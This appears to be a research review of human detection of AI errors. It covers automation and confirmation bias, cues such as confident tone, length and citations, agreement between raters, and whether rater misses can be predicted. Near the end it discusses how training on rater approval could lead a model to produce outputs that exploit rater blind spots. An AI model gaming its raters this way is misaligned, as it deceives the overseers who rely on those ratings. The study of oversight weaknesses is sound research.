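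Written comments suggest this happened because many participants looked for something that contradicted GPT-4 and took its absence as support. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's beliefs. People may first accept an answer because of automation bias, then become surer of it when they check because of confirmation bias.

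It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident after a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose a search exposes a wrong answer 20% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should become 79% confident. But average confidence across all wrong answers, including the ones the search exposes, should fall to 63%. A rise in that average suggests people read too much into finding nothing. With only 12 wrong answers, it's also possible that the web was unusually misleading on several of them.

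### Compared with simple deference

The participants scored slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer without any research. If they took 20 minutes per question, they spent roughly 1,700 hours on research.

That doesn't mean they caught no errors. If $p$ is the share of answers the model gets right, and $H$ and $F$ are again the detection and false-alarm rates, a person's accuracy on questions with two answers is

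$$p(1-F) + (1-p)H,$$

which beats simple deference only if $H/F > p/(1-p)$. With a model that is right 75% of the time, people must flag wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they flag right ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19.

Two groups can therefore both reach 74% accuracy with very different detection rates. One could catch 11% of errors with 5% false alarms, and the other 41% with 15% false alarms. The second group would be far more useful to a developer who wants to find errors and can double-check the flags.

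The preliminary experiment gives enough detail to estimate both rates. In it, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had got three right and one wrong when the researchers asked it directly. People answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversations and 71% after. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers. The detection rate was therefore about twice the rate of rejecting right answers, which is too low to do better than accepting every answer.

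In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several queries, or both. Contradictions may become a less useful sign of error as models become more consistent.

Half of these participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which is weak evidence of a benefit. But in an unplanned analysis, they did significantly better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Reading arguments for both answers may have made people less inclined to defer to GPT-3.5.

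Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022, finding that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The researchers suggest that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

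Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, and those questions are no easier for the model than the rest. If they use their own answers where they know them and accept the model's elsewhere, they score $m + k(1-m)$, where $m$ is the model's accuracy. Someone who knows 40% of the answers would raise a score of 60% to 76%, but a score of 95% only to 97%, and would catch no errors on unfamiliar questions in either case. The message counts are only modest evidence for this account, since people also tend to ask more about questions they find difficult.

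Another ten freelancers, in the same setting as the main experiment, researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but the two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers. The two worst scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and wasn't part of the random assignment, so its results don't establish that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered the others' scores.

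Still, their results suggest a different way to use raters. A developer could have people answer each question without seeing the model's answer, then flag every disagreement. If people are right 73% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, this would catch 73% of the model's errors and wrongly flag 27% of its right answers. The detection rate would probably be lower in practice, because some questions are hard for both people and the model.

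### Laypeople and specialists on the same material

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found that specialists caught fewer errors than non-specialists, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main cause of misses. Twenty people and GPT-5 looked for errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, section by section. Other medical professionals, recruited separately, then judged the sections on which these checks disagreed.

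| Raters | Errors caught (95% interval) | Flags that were right | Had to find a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 AI researchers | 37% (29–44%) | 90% | Yes |
| 6 students in medical training | 22% (19–26%) | 89% | Yes |
| 8 medical experts | 12% (9–14%) | 80% | No |

The last column shows a likely explanation. AI researchers and students had to find at least one trustworthy web page for each answer, while medical experts could rely on memory. The AI researchers also worked on a related project and may have cared more about the result. The table suggests that medical training doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. It is poor evidence that training makes raters worse, because the groups saw different, though overlapping, sets of answers and none had more than eight people.

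Two opposing biases also make all three rates somewhat uncertain. The first raters were told they needn't verify references, but the later judges could count a bad citation as an error, which makes the raters look worse. But an error that neither GPT-5 nor any rater noticed usually didn't reach the judges, which makes the raters look better.

The later judges, who saw comments from the first raters and GPT-5, found errors in about 84% of the disputed sections. So medical professionals can often recognise an error once someone points to it, although a persuasive but mistaken comment could also have swayed the judges. Cecil and Freedman also collected overall ratings. When an answer had only one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

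In radiology, experience seems to reduce deference to AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Read correctly with a right suggestion | Read correctly with a wrong suggestion |
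|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 among all participants. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

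Comparing detection rates across studies would be misleading. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 users judged medical advice from a chatbot; 42% disagreed with inaccurate advice about chest pain, and 76.5% disagreed with another inaccurate answer. Both rates exceed the medical experts' 12% detection rate in Cecil and Freedman's data, but the users were judging whole pieces of advice, some of which may have been obviously bad, while the experts were searching long answers for subtle mistakes.

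Some studies include both experts and non-experts but don't give comparable detection rates. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same answers, but only the physicians had to flag invented facts. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) had experts and non-experts judge the same steps in medical calculations, but its agreement rates don't show which group caught more errors. The two groups agreed with each other on 67% to 91% of judgments, depending on the type of step, while a language model agreed with the experts on 78% to 98%.

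There is less evidence from law. In the confirmation-bias experiment, participants who reported legal or medical experience did not do significantly better. But the analysis tested for an advantage across all four subjects combined, and legal experience is unlikely to help with surgery or Lojban.

### What FindTheFlaws makes possible

A proper comparison of how well laypeople and specialists catch errors requires solutions whose errors are already known. FindTheFlaws (Recchia et al.) provides these in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. The datasets contain long solutions with expert annotations that either confirm a solution is correct or identify its errors.

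A judge can be asked to say whether a solution is right, or to describe its first error, which is then compared with the expert's description. The best language models scored similarly on the first test but varied more on the second.

One human expert also took both tests on the medical dataset, and almost all of the models did better. A single person can't represent the profession, and Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians together might have scored higher.

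The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. The results suggest that models can find some errors this way that they miss when they see only the flawed solution. The same comparison might help human raters, since people can notice that two solutions diverge without being experts. However, it requires a correct solution, which developers often lack for the hardest problems.

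Researchers could use the collection to give the same flawed solutions to laypeople, students and specialists. If specialists catch an error that laypeople miss, that suggests the laypeople lack the necessary knowledge, whereas an error that everyone misses is probably hard to find. To measure deference, researchers could tell half of each group that the solution came from a highly accurate model and the other half that it came from a student.

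### Specialists who had the right answer

The clearest evidence that specialists defer to a model comes from those who were right before they saw its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

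The system raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Chance can't easily explain a gap that large, but the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Either way, unlike most participants in the citation experiments, these specialists had read the sources they were rating, and many still gave up a right answer.

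Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The suggestions available to one group were error-free, while those available to the other contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the errors affected three of the six cases, and the average diagnostic score was 73.3% in the group with errors and 84.9% in the other. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

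This comparison shows how much worse the physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. It doesn't show how they would have done alone, so part of the 12-point gap may exist because the second group never got helpful advice, rather than because they abandoned right answers.

Automation bias can also look rare, depending on how researchers count it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases in an experiment on computational pathology. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted harmful adoption of a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in 120 of those readings, and pathologists can adopt a wrong prediction only when there is one, so the relevant rate is 10%.

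That rate is still much lower than the rates in dermatology and mammography. Access to the evidence can't fully explain the difference, because pathologists had the tissue image and radiologists had the mammogram. Dratsch and colleagues first built trust and then made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and their simulated errors may have been more tempting than the real model's errors.

### Do the other cues matter more to people who know less?

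Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect that people who can't judge the content rely more on tone or citations. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and raters flag any answer that seems more likely wrong than right. A reassuring cue, such as a confident tone, lowers the rater's estimate of the log-odds of an error by $c$. This is equivalent to raising the threshold for flagging by $c/d'$, where $d'$ is the rater's sensitivity, so the same cue has a larger effect on a rater with low sensitivity.

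For example, let $c = 0.5$, which would lower an even chance of an error to 38%.

| Rater's sensitivity ($d'$) | Errors caught without the cue | Errors caught with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 23% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |

The calculation assumes that everyone gives the cue the same weight and knows how reliable their own judgment is, but either assumption could be wrong. A specialist may ignore a confident tone, knowing that models write confidently about everything. They may also find citations more persuasive than a layperson does, because they understand the source and recognise the journal. The dermatologists' results are compatible with this.

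Park and colleagues varied tone, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues varied citations, but neither group compared laypeople with specialists. Dratsch and colleagues, and Cecil and Freedman, compared people with different training but did not vary the appearance of the advice. None of these experiments can show whether a cue has a larger effect on people who know less.

An experiment could test whether unfamiliarity with a subject changes how assertive wording affects error detection. Researchers would teach a random half of the participants the relevant material, then show everyone the same right and wrong answers in plain or assertive wording. If assertive wording lowered detection by ten percentage points among untaught participants and five among taught ones, researchers would need about 3,100 judgments of flawed answers in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference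 between the two effects. They would need more if each participant contributed many judgments.

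## Whether the cues work alike in different groups of raters

Raters differ in knowledge, language, pay, training and attitude to AI, and much of the evidence on tone, length and citations comes from Americans recruited online. A developer whose raters are lawyers in Munich needs to know whether the same cues would mislead them.

A cue that works "alike" in every group might change detection in the same direction, by the same amount, or for the same errors. In the following invented example, accountants and nurses check four flawed answers, first in plain and then in assertive wording. The percentages show the share of each group that catches the error.

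| Error | Accountants | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | 50% → 20% | 90% → 90% |
| Wrong side effect | 50% → 30% | 90% → 90% |
| Wrong tax rate | 90% → 90% | 50% → 20% |
| Wrong filing deadline | 90% → 90% | 50% → 30% |
| Average | 70% → 57.5% | 70% → 57.5% |

Assertive wording lowers the share of errors caught by the same average amount in both groups, but it makes accountants miss medical errors and nurses miss tax errors. A developer who adds raters can therefore catch more errors by mixing the two groups. If two accountants independently check each assertive answer, at least one of them catches the error 71% of the time on average, compared with 92.5% for one accountant and one nurse. Replacing an accountant with a nurse would make no difference if the wording made both groups miss the same errors.

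### Two groups judge the same answers

Few researchers have shown the same flawed answers to different groups of raters. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50.

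Raters saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. One group consisted of 377 US crowdworkers. The other consisted of 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, although the questions needed no special knowledge. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A lead of $d$ points means that an answer should win with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, with a tie as half a win. The ratings imply these chances:

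| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Long answer with several major errors beats short correct answer | 58% | 31% |

Crowdworkers and experts both rated the long version of every kind of answer higher than the short one, but they differed on whether length could make up for errors. Crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, while experts rated the short correct ones higher. Some of the major errors were hard to overlook, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

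The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, about 33 for each kind of answer, so their percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. The ratings also measure preference, so a crowdworker might have noticed the coffee advice and still found the longer answer more useful. But when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, crowdworkers rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963). This suggests many of them missed the errors or weren't reading carefully.

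### Confident wording in four languages

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they had recruited only people in the US for their experiments on tone and that people from other cultures might read the same phrases differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese.

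Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, they saw only the opening of the AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. Because the same people did the task in both languages, the researchers could separate the effect of language from differences between people.

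The table shows how often participants relied on strongly worded openings. It also shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was wrong when it used strong wording in a separate multiple-choice test. The last row is the product of these two rates.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
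| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

In all four languages, people relied on strong wording more often than on hedges, but how much they relied on it varied. They relied on it somewhat less in German than in English. When Rathi and colleagues compared the same people's choices in French and English, they found that phrases in the two languages had roughly the same effect. French seems to show a larger drop than German only when compared with the overall English figure, which averages all three groups of bilinguals.

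Japanese differed most, with participants relying on answers more than they did in English, whether the phrasing was strong, moderate or hedged. This is probably because Japanese speakers routinely hedge, so a phrase meaning "I think" tells a Japanese reader less about whether the speaker is unsure. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where hedges made up 59% of its expressions of certainty or doubt. Readers partly discounted these hedges, so the hedging may make them less careful than a developer might expect.

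The comparison depends on "weak" phrases being equally weak in each language. Three annotators rated the phrases in each language, but their agreement was only 0.37 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. If the Japanese hedges expressed slightly more confidence than the English ones, people would have had good reason to rely on them more.

The last row of the table covers only strongly worded answers and doesn't account for how often a model gives them. It also multiplies an error rate from exam questions by a reliance rate from geography questions. It therefore doesn't show that Japanese users accept 1.6 times as many wrong answers overall.

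Participants never saw an answer, so they had no errors to catch. The experiment shows whether a phrase would prompt people to check. If Japanese readers check fewer hedged answers, they should miss more of the errors in those answers, but testing that would require complete answers with known errors.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

People who speak the same language can also differ in how readily they accept what an AI tells them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both misses and false alarms among 2,784 US crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as an AI's. Experts had already established the correct figures.

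Each participant's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong. They also varied whether people who rejected a suggestion had to type in the correct figure, and whether the most accurate participants could earn a bonus.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also raised more false alarms. They may have been more willing to flag suggestions without being better at telling right from wrong. Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so flagging a few more suggestions, whether right or wrong, would by itself raise accuracy slightly. Their accuracy advantage might have disappeared if only one suggestion in ten had been wrong.

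Beck and colleagues conclude that attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. But performance also varied with sex, age and ethnicity, and people over 34, for example, missed fewer errors than younger people. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so general caution might explain both a sceptical view of AI and careful checking. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with the more favourable views, which suggests that developers who recruit crowdworkers in the usual way won't get many sceptics.

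The researchers also warn that people who work on AI may miss more errors because they tend to view it favourably. Cecil and Freedman's medical data suggest the opposite, but the AI researchers in that study also had to look for sources, so how people do the task may matter more than how they view AI.

Having to type in a correct figure made people flag less. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared in a model that controlled for their other characteristics. The extra work mostly raised their threshold for flagging. Developers who ask raters to explain or fix every error may get fewer errors reported.

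Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no difference. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Three suggestions may be too few to create a lasting impression, or participants may have checked each table independently of the earlier ones.

The kind of error mattered far more than the task design. People caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as valid. They also rejected one correct suggestion 79% of the time because understanding it required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions.

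Every suggestion used the same short sentence, so the experiment shows who misses errors but not whether tone or length affects sceptics and enthusiasts differently. An assertive answer may reassure sceptics less than enthusiasts. Hedging may also help sceptics less, if they already doubt everything the model writes.

### Three researchers as raters

In most experiments on cues, the raters were strangers recruited for the study. In *Plausibility as Failure*, they were three of the study's own six researchers, a communication and technology team at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. Another member collected and anonymised the answers, which came from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. The other two analysed the evaluations.

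They did this in three rounds. The first had ten questions about real events, such as the Olympic Games, and a long list of criteria to score from 1 to 5. The second had seven everyday problems, such as the rights of bus passengers after a delay, with questions about clarity and satisfaction. The third had six questions meant to mislead the chatbots, some about things that didn't exist, and a simpler form for reporting errors.

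The evaluators often treated long answers and numerous references as signs of quality. On the bus question, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386. The analysts thought Gemini's extra text and references created an illusion of validity, which the evaluators didn't always notice. The paper's examples of evaluators valuing dense answers with many references include a ChatGPT answer about AI in schools that cited Reddit posts and pages that didn't exist.

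The evaluators also mixed up the criteria, for instance by marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth. This fits Hosking and colleagues' suggestion that a general impression affects judgments about facts. For one answer about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest score for relevance, another the middle score and the third the highest.

The paper's clearest example of a missed error is debatable. In the third round, the researchers asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. None of the evaluators reported a problem with Gemini's answer, which correctly said that there was no such charter but then listed UNESCO's other work in the field as if that answered the question. Whether this counts as an error depends on how strictly one judges the answer.

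This method can find examples of people's mistakes, and the evaluators' comments offer reasons for them, which a detection rate can't. The method can't show how much fluency or citations contributed, because the researchers didn't vary either one while keeping the content fixed, and they changed the questions, the form and the date of the evaluation between rounds. An evaluator who overlooked an error in a long answer might also have overlooked it in a short one. The paper's central claim, that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent, is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the study didn't measure that effect.

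The evaluators study AI systems and knew the purpose of the research, yet they missed some of the problems that the analysts found. Familiarity with AI is therefore not enough to catch every error. The evaluators also reported an overwhelming workload, so fatigue may explain some of the misses.

### How far raters agree

If a cue hides the same errors from everyone, raters should agree about which outputs look sound. Cohen's kappa measures agreement as

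$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which has a similar scale and works for any number of raters.

Raters agree most when they have the answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) gave two annotators verified answers and evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language trained for 45 minutes and then compared original sentences with altered ones. Their kappa was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. McAleese and colleagues also found that people who compared code reviews agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

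Raters agree less when they have to find the problem themselves. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), ten annotators compared answers with the arguments the model was supposed to use. Agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for invented content and 0.73 for omitted arguments. Omissions are usually hard to notice, but these annotators had a list of what the answer should contain. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) lists agreement scores of about 0.7 for each of three earlier datasets on factual consistency.

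Annotators agree less when they have to judge borderline cases. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of flawed summaries, reports an agreement score (alpha) of 0.75 for clear cases but 0.58 when annotators also had to separate out questionable ones. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

Raters agree even less on overall preferences. Kappa between crowdworkers and experts in Wu and Aji's study was 0.08, barely above chance. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts agreed moderately on which answer was better in history and law, but only slightly in physics and chemistry.

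Raters who often agree don't necessarily catch most errors, and low agreement isn't always a bad sign. Suppose one output in five is flawed, and two raters each catch half of the errors and independently mistakenly flag 5% of sound outputs.

| | Raters miss errors independently | Raters miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Errors caught by at least one rater | 75% | 50% |

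The pair with the higher kappa catches fewer errors. A developer who judged quality by agreement would choose this pair, and hiring more raters like them wouldn't help. In the annotation study on controversial topics, however, the majority vote of five people matched the researchers' labels for invented content on 90% of answers, even though individual annotators agreed only moderately, so at least some of their mistakes must have cancelled out.

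Low agreement can also mean that raters use different definitions. *Halluscoring 2026* told its annotators to count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but only as an ordinary error if the model expressed uncertainty. Under that rule, tone partly determines the correct label. In such data, rates of "hallucination" will differ between assertive and hedged answers even if raters notice every wrong claim.

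### Which groups took part

The next table sets out who took part in the research on each cue and what the researchers found.

| Cue | Groups | Direction | Detection data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | Crowdworkers; bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese | Crowdworkers flagged less; bilinguals relied more on strong wording than on hedges in every language | Crowdworkers only |
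| Length | US adults online; crowdworkers; graduates; professionals | Longer answers gained more confidence and votes; professionals caught most errors at medium length | Professionals only |
| Layout | Students; visitors to online arenas | Some layouts helped students and others hurt; arena visitors favoured formatting | Students only |
| Citations | US adults online; students; physicians | US adults accepted fewer wrong answers; physicians more often gave up a right answer if they thought a source supported the wrong one | None; studies measured trust, clicks or acceptance of wrong answers |
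| Unfamiliar subject | Freelancers; students; AI researchers; medical specialists | Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more; medical experts caught fewer errors than students | Several groups, but not under equal conditions |

Only one kind of rater has provided detection data for tone, length and layout, so it is too early to say whether these cues work alike in different groups. Speakers of languages other than English appear in only one row, and all of them also spoke English.

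Comparing studies won't settle whether the cues work alike in different groups of raters, because the studies also differ in task, model and error type. For example, if length affected the professionals in Friedman and colleagues' experiment differently from the US adults in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, their jobs would be only one possible explanation.

Researchers could instead show several groups the same flawed answers in two wordings. But testing whether the wording hides the same errors in each group would take many participants. For a single error, detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of raters who catch it, with 80% probability, requires about 390 people per wording in each group, or about 1,550 for two groups. A comparison over many errors could use fewer people per error but would still need far more judgments than a comparison of averages.

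### Would trained, well-paid raters escape?

These results may apply only partly to professional raters, since crowdworkers get a few dollars for a quick task and have no training in finding errors. The experts in Wu and Aji's study penalised major errors more than the crowdworkers did. But pay and training have had mixed effects where researchers tested them.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a bonus had no meaningful effect on misses, false alarms or accuracy. The bonus was small, £0.75 on top of £1.95, and only the top tenth of participants received it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result. Raters working without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus didn't appear to reduce over-reliance among AI-assisted raters either.

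*When Thinking Pays Off* provides the strongest evidence for paying more. In one of its payment schemes, people earned a bonus for working out certain tasks themselves, and they relied on the AI for 10% of those tasks and 45% of the others. The scheme was meant to place bonuses where human effort was most valuable, so the tasks may have differed in other ways. Some participants also claimed the bonus by choosing to "solve" a task and then copying the AI's answer, especially when every task carried a bonus, so a developer who pays for visible effort may not get real effort.

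Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that higher pay reduced over-reliance, but their participants could expose a wrong answer by tracing a path through a maze. Higher pay can lead people to check, but checking is only the first step in catching an error. Someone who doesn't know the accounting rules for emissions won't find a violation of them just because they are paid more.

The small experiment by Friedman and colleagues doesn't support the idea that good pay removes the effect of length. Its well-paid professionals still caught fewer errors in short answers than in medium-length ones.

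The evidence on training is harder to interpret. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the original report of the diagnosis trial, states that the physicians' training covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose AI suggestions included deliberate errors still chose the right leading diagnosis in only 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with error-free suggestions. Because every physician had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

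An older test of skilled readers comes from scientific peer review, though people wrote the texts. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. Since experienced reviewers caught only around 30% of the errors, it is less surprising that raters of model outputs miss so much.

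*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, which tested workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback from editors. Overall, this training had no measurable effect on the quality of reviews, but the results varied widely between trials, so some kinds of training may work.

More specific help has worked better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers used an online tool based on a standard checklist for clinical trials. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. The study doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool, but a checklist is useful for catching omissions because it lists what to look for when nothing in the text looks wrong. It would help less with a false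 date, which a rater still has to look up.

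## How well a language model can predict which errors will be caught

A checklist for omissions is useful because people predictably miss this kind of error. If a few simple rules about which errors people miss could predict most misses, a developer could send the riskiest outputs to a second rater. A language model that had learned the same rules could also produce errors that raters tend to overlook. Both possibilities depend on how accurate the predictions are and what resources they require.

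### The claim that rater errors are predictable

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, claims that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best predictor of human ratings must also predict these errors, so it will predict high scores for outputs that mislead raters. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill its operators. That conclusion depends on much besides the psychology of raters, but researchers can test separately whether raters' errors are predictable.

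The passage contains no examples or data. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* opens with a careful reader who is puzzled by the passage and asks what they are missing.

Adding more raters helps only with irregular errors. If each rater has a 40% chance of missing an error, a majority will miss it 32% of the time with five raters and 15% of the time with 25. If each has a 60% chance, the figures are 68% with five raters and about 85% with 25.

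"Predictable" leaves open how much a prediction requires. It might need only a few features, such as tone, length and the number of citations. It might need so little model capacity that even a model too weak to find the error could predict who will miss it. It might need few labelled examples, meaning past outputs for which someone recorded whether raters caught the error. Or it might need no knowledge of the individual rater.

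A simple rule can be hard to apply. The rule "raters miss omissions" uses one feature and covers all raters, but it can take an expert to see that an answer has left something out.

*Plausibility as Failure* emphasises three cues that could serve as features: length, formality and the number of citations. It does not test whether they can predict a new judgment.

### A real effect can predict very little

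A real effect on the average judgment can still be of little help in predicting any one judgment. If a share $p$ of people flag a certain kind of output, the best guess about one person's judgment is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Park and colleagues' percentages for confident, neutral and hedged reasoning chains show how little knowing a chain's tone can improve that guess. The table assumes groups of equal size.

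| What the predictor knows | Best guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chain | Not flagged | 54.0% |
| Its tone | Flagged if hedged, otherwise not | 54.3% |
| That it has an error | Flagged | 58.2% |
| That it has an error, and which type | Not flagged if an omission, otherwise flagged | 65.3% |

Knowing the tone raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, although confident chains were flagged almost ten percentage points less often than hedged ones. Accuracy doesn't reflect a drop in the chance of being flagged from 47% to 40.5%, because the best guess is "not flagged" either way. AUC, which measures how well flagged chains can be told from unflagged ones, does reflect such changes. It is 0.54 with tone and 0.64 with error type, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

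A chain's verdict is as easy to see as its tone, and it better predicts whether raters will catch an error. Based on the rates in the first version of the paper, knowing whether a flawed chain reached the popular verdict would raise prediction accuracy from about 58% to 62%.

A cue that only weakly predicts single judgments can still do harm. At Park and colleagues' rates, 1,000 judgments would produce 470 flags for neutral wording and 405 for confident wording. Training that rewards unflagged outputs can therefore favor confident wording.

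The type of error predicts whether raters will catch it better than tone does. One rater would miss about 61 of 100 omissions, compared with 42 of 100 errors of mixed types. But error type isn't a surface feature, and using it requires knowing that the chain contains an error and what kind it is. A developer who knows where the errors are can correct them instead of planning second checks, so error type is mainly useful for learning about raters from planted errors.

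### How disagreement limits prediction

Even a perfect predictor would often be wrong about individual raters, because raters disagree about the same output. Suppose 70% of raters catch each error in a set. The best guess for every rater is "caught", which is wrong 30% of the time, and more information about the outputs could not improve it.

Agreement between raters shows roughly where this ceiling lies. Let $a$ be the share of outputs on which two randomly chosen raters agree about whether to flag. A predictor that knows exactly what share of raters would flag each output, but nothing about the individual raters, has an accuracy between

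$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big).$$

The ceiling on accuracy reaches its upper limit when all outputs are equally contentious. In the example above, two raters agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), and the upper limit is 70%. If raters flag half of the outputs overall and Cohen's kappa is 0.33, they agree on about two-thirds of the outputs, and the ceiling is between 67% and 79%.

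In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, with an average kappa of 0.33. All five agreed on about a quarter of the responses. A language model that judged the same responses did better where people agreed. On a two-way version of the task, it scored 0.93 where all five agreed, 0.80 where a majority did, and 0.755 where the most common label had only a plurality. Disagreement probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because responses that people agree about may also be easier to judge.

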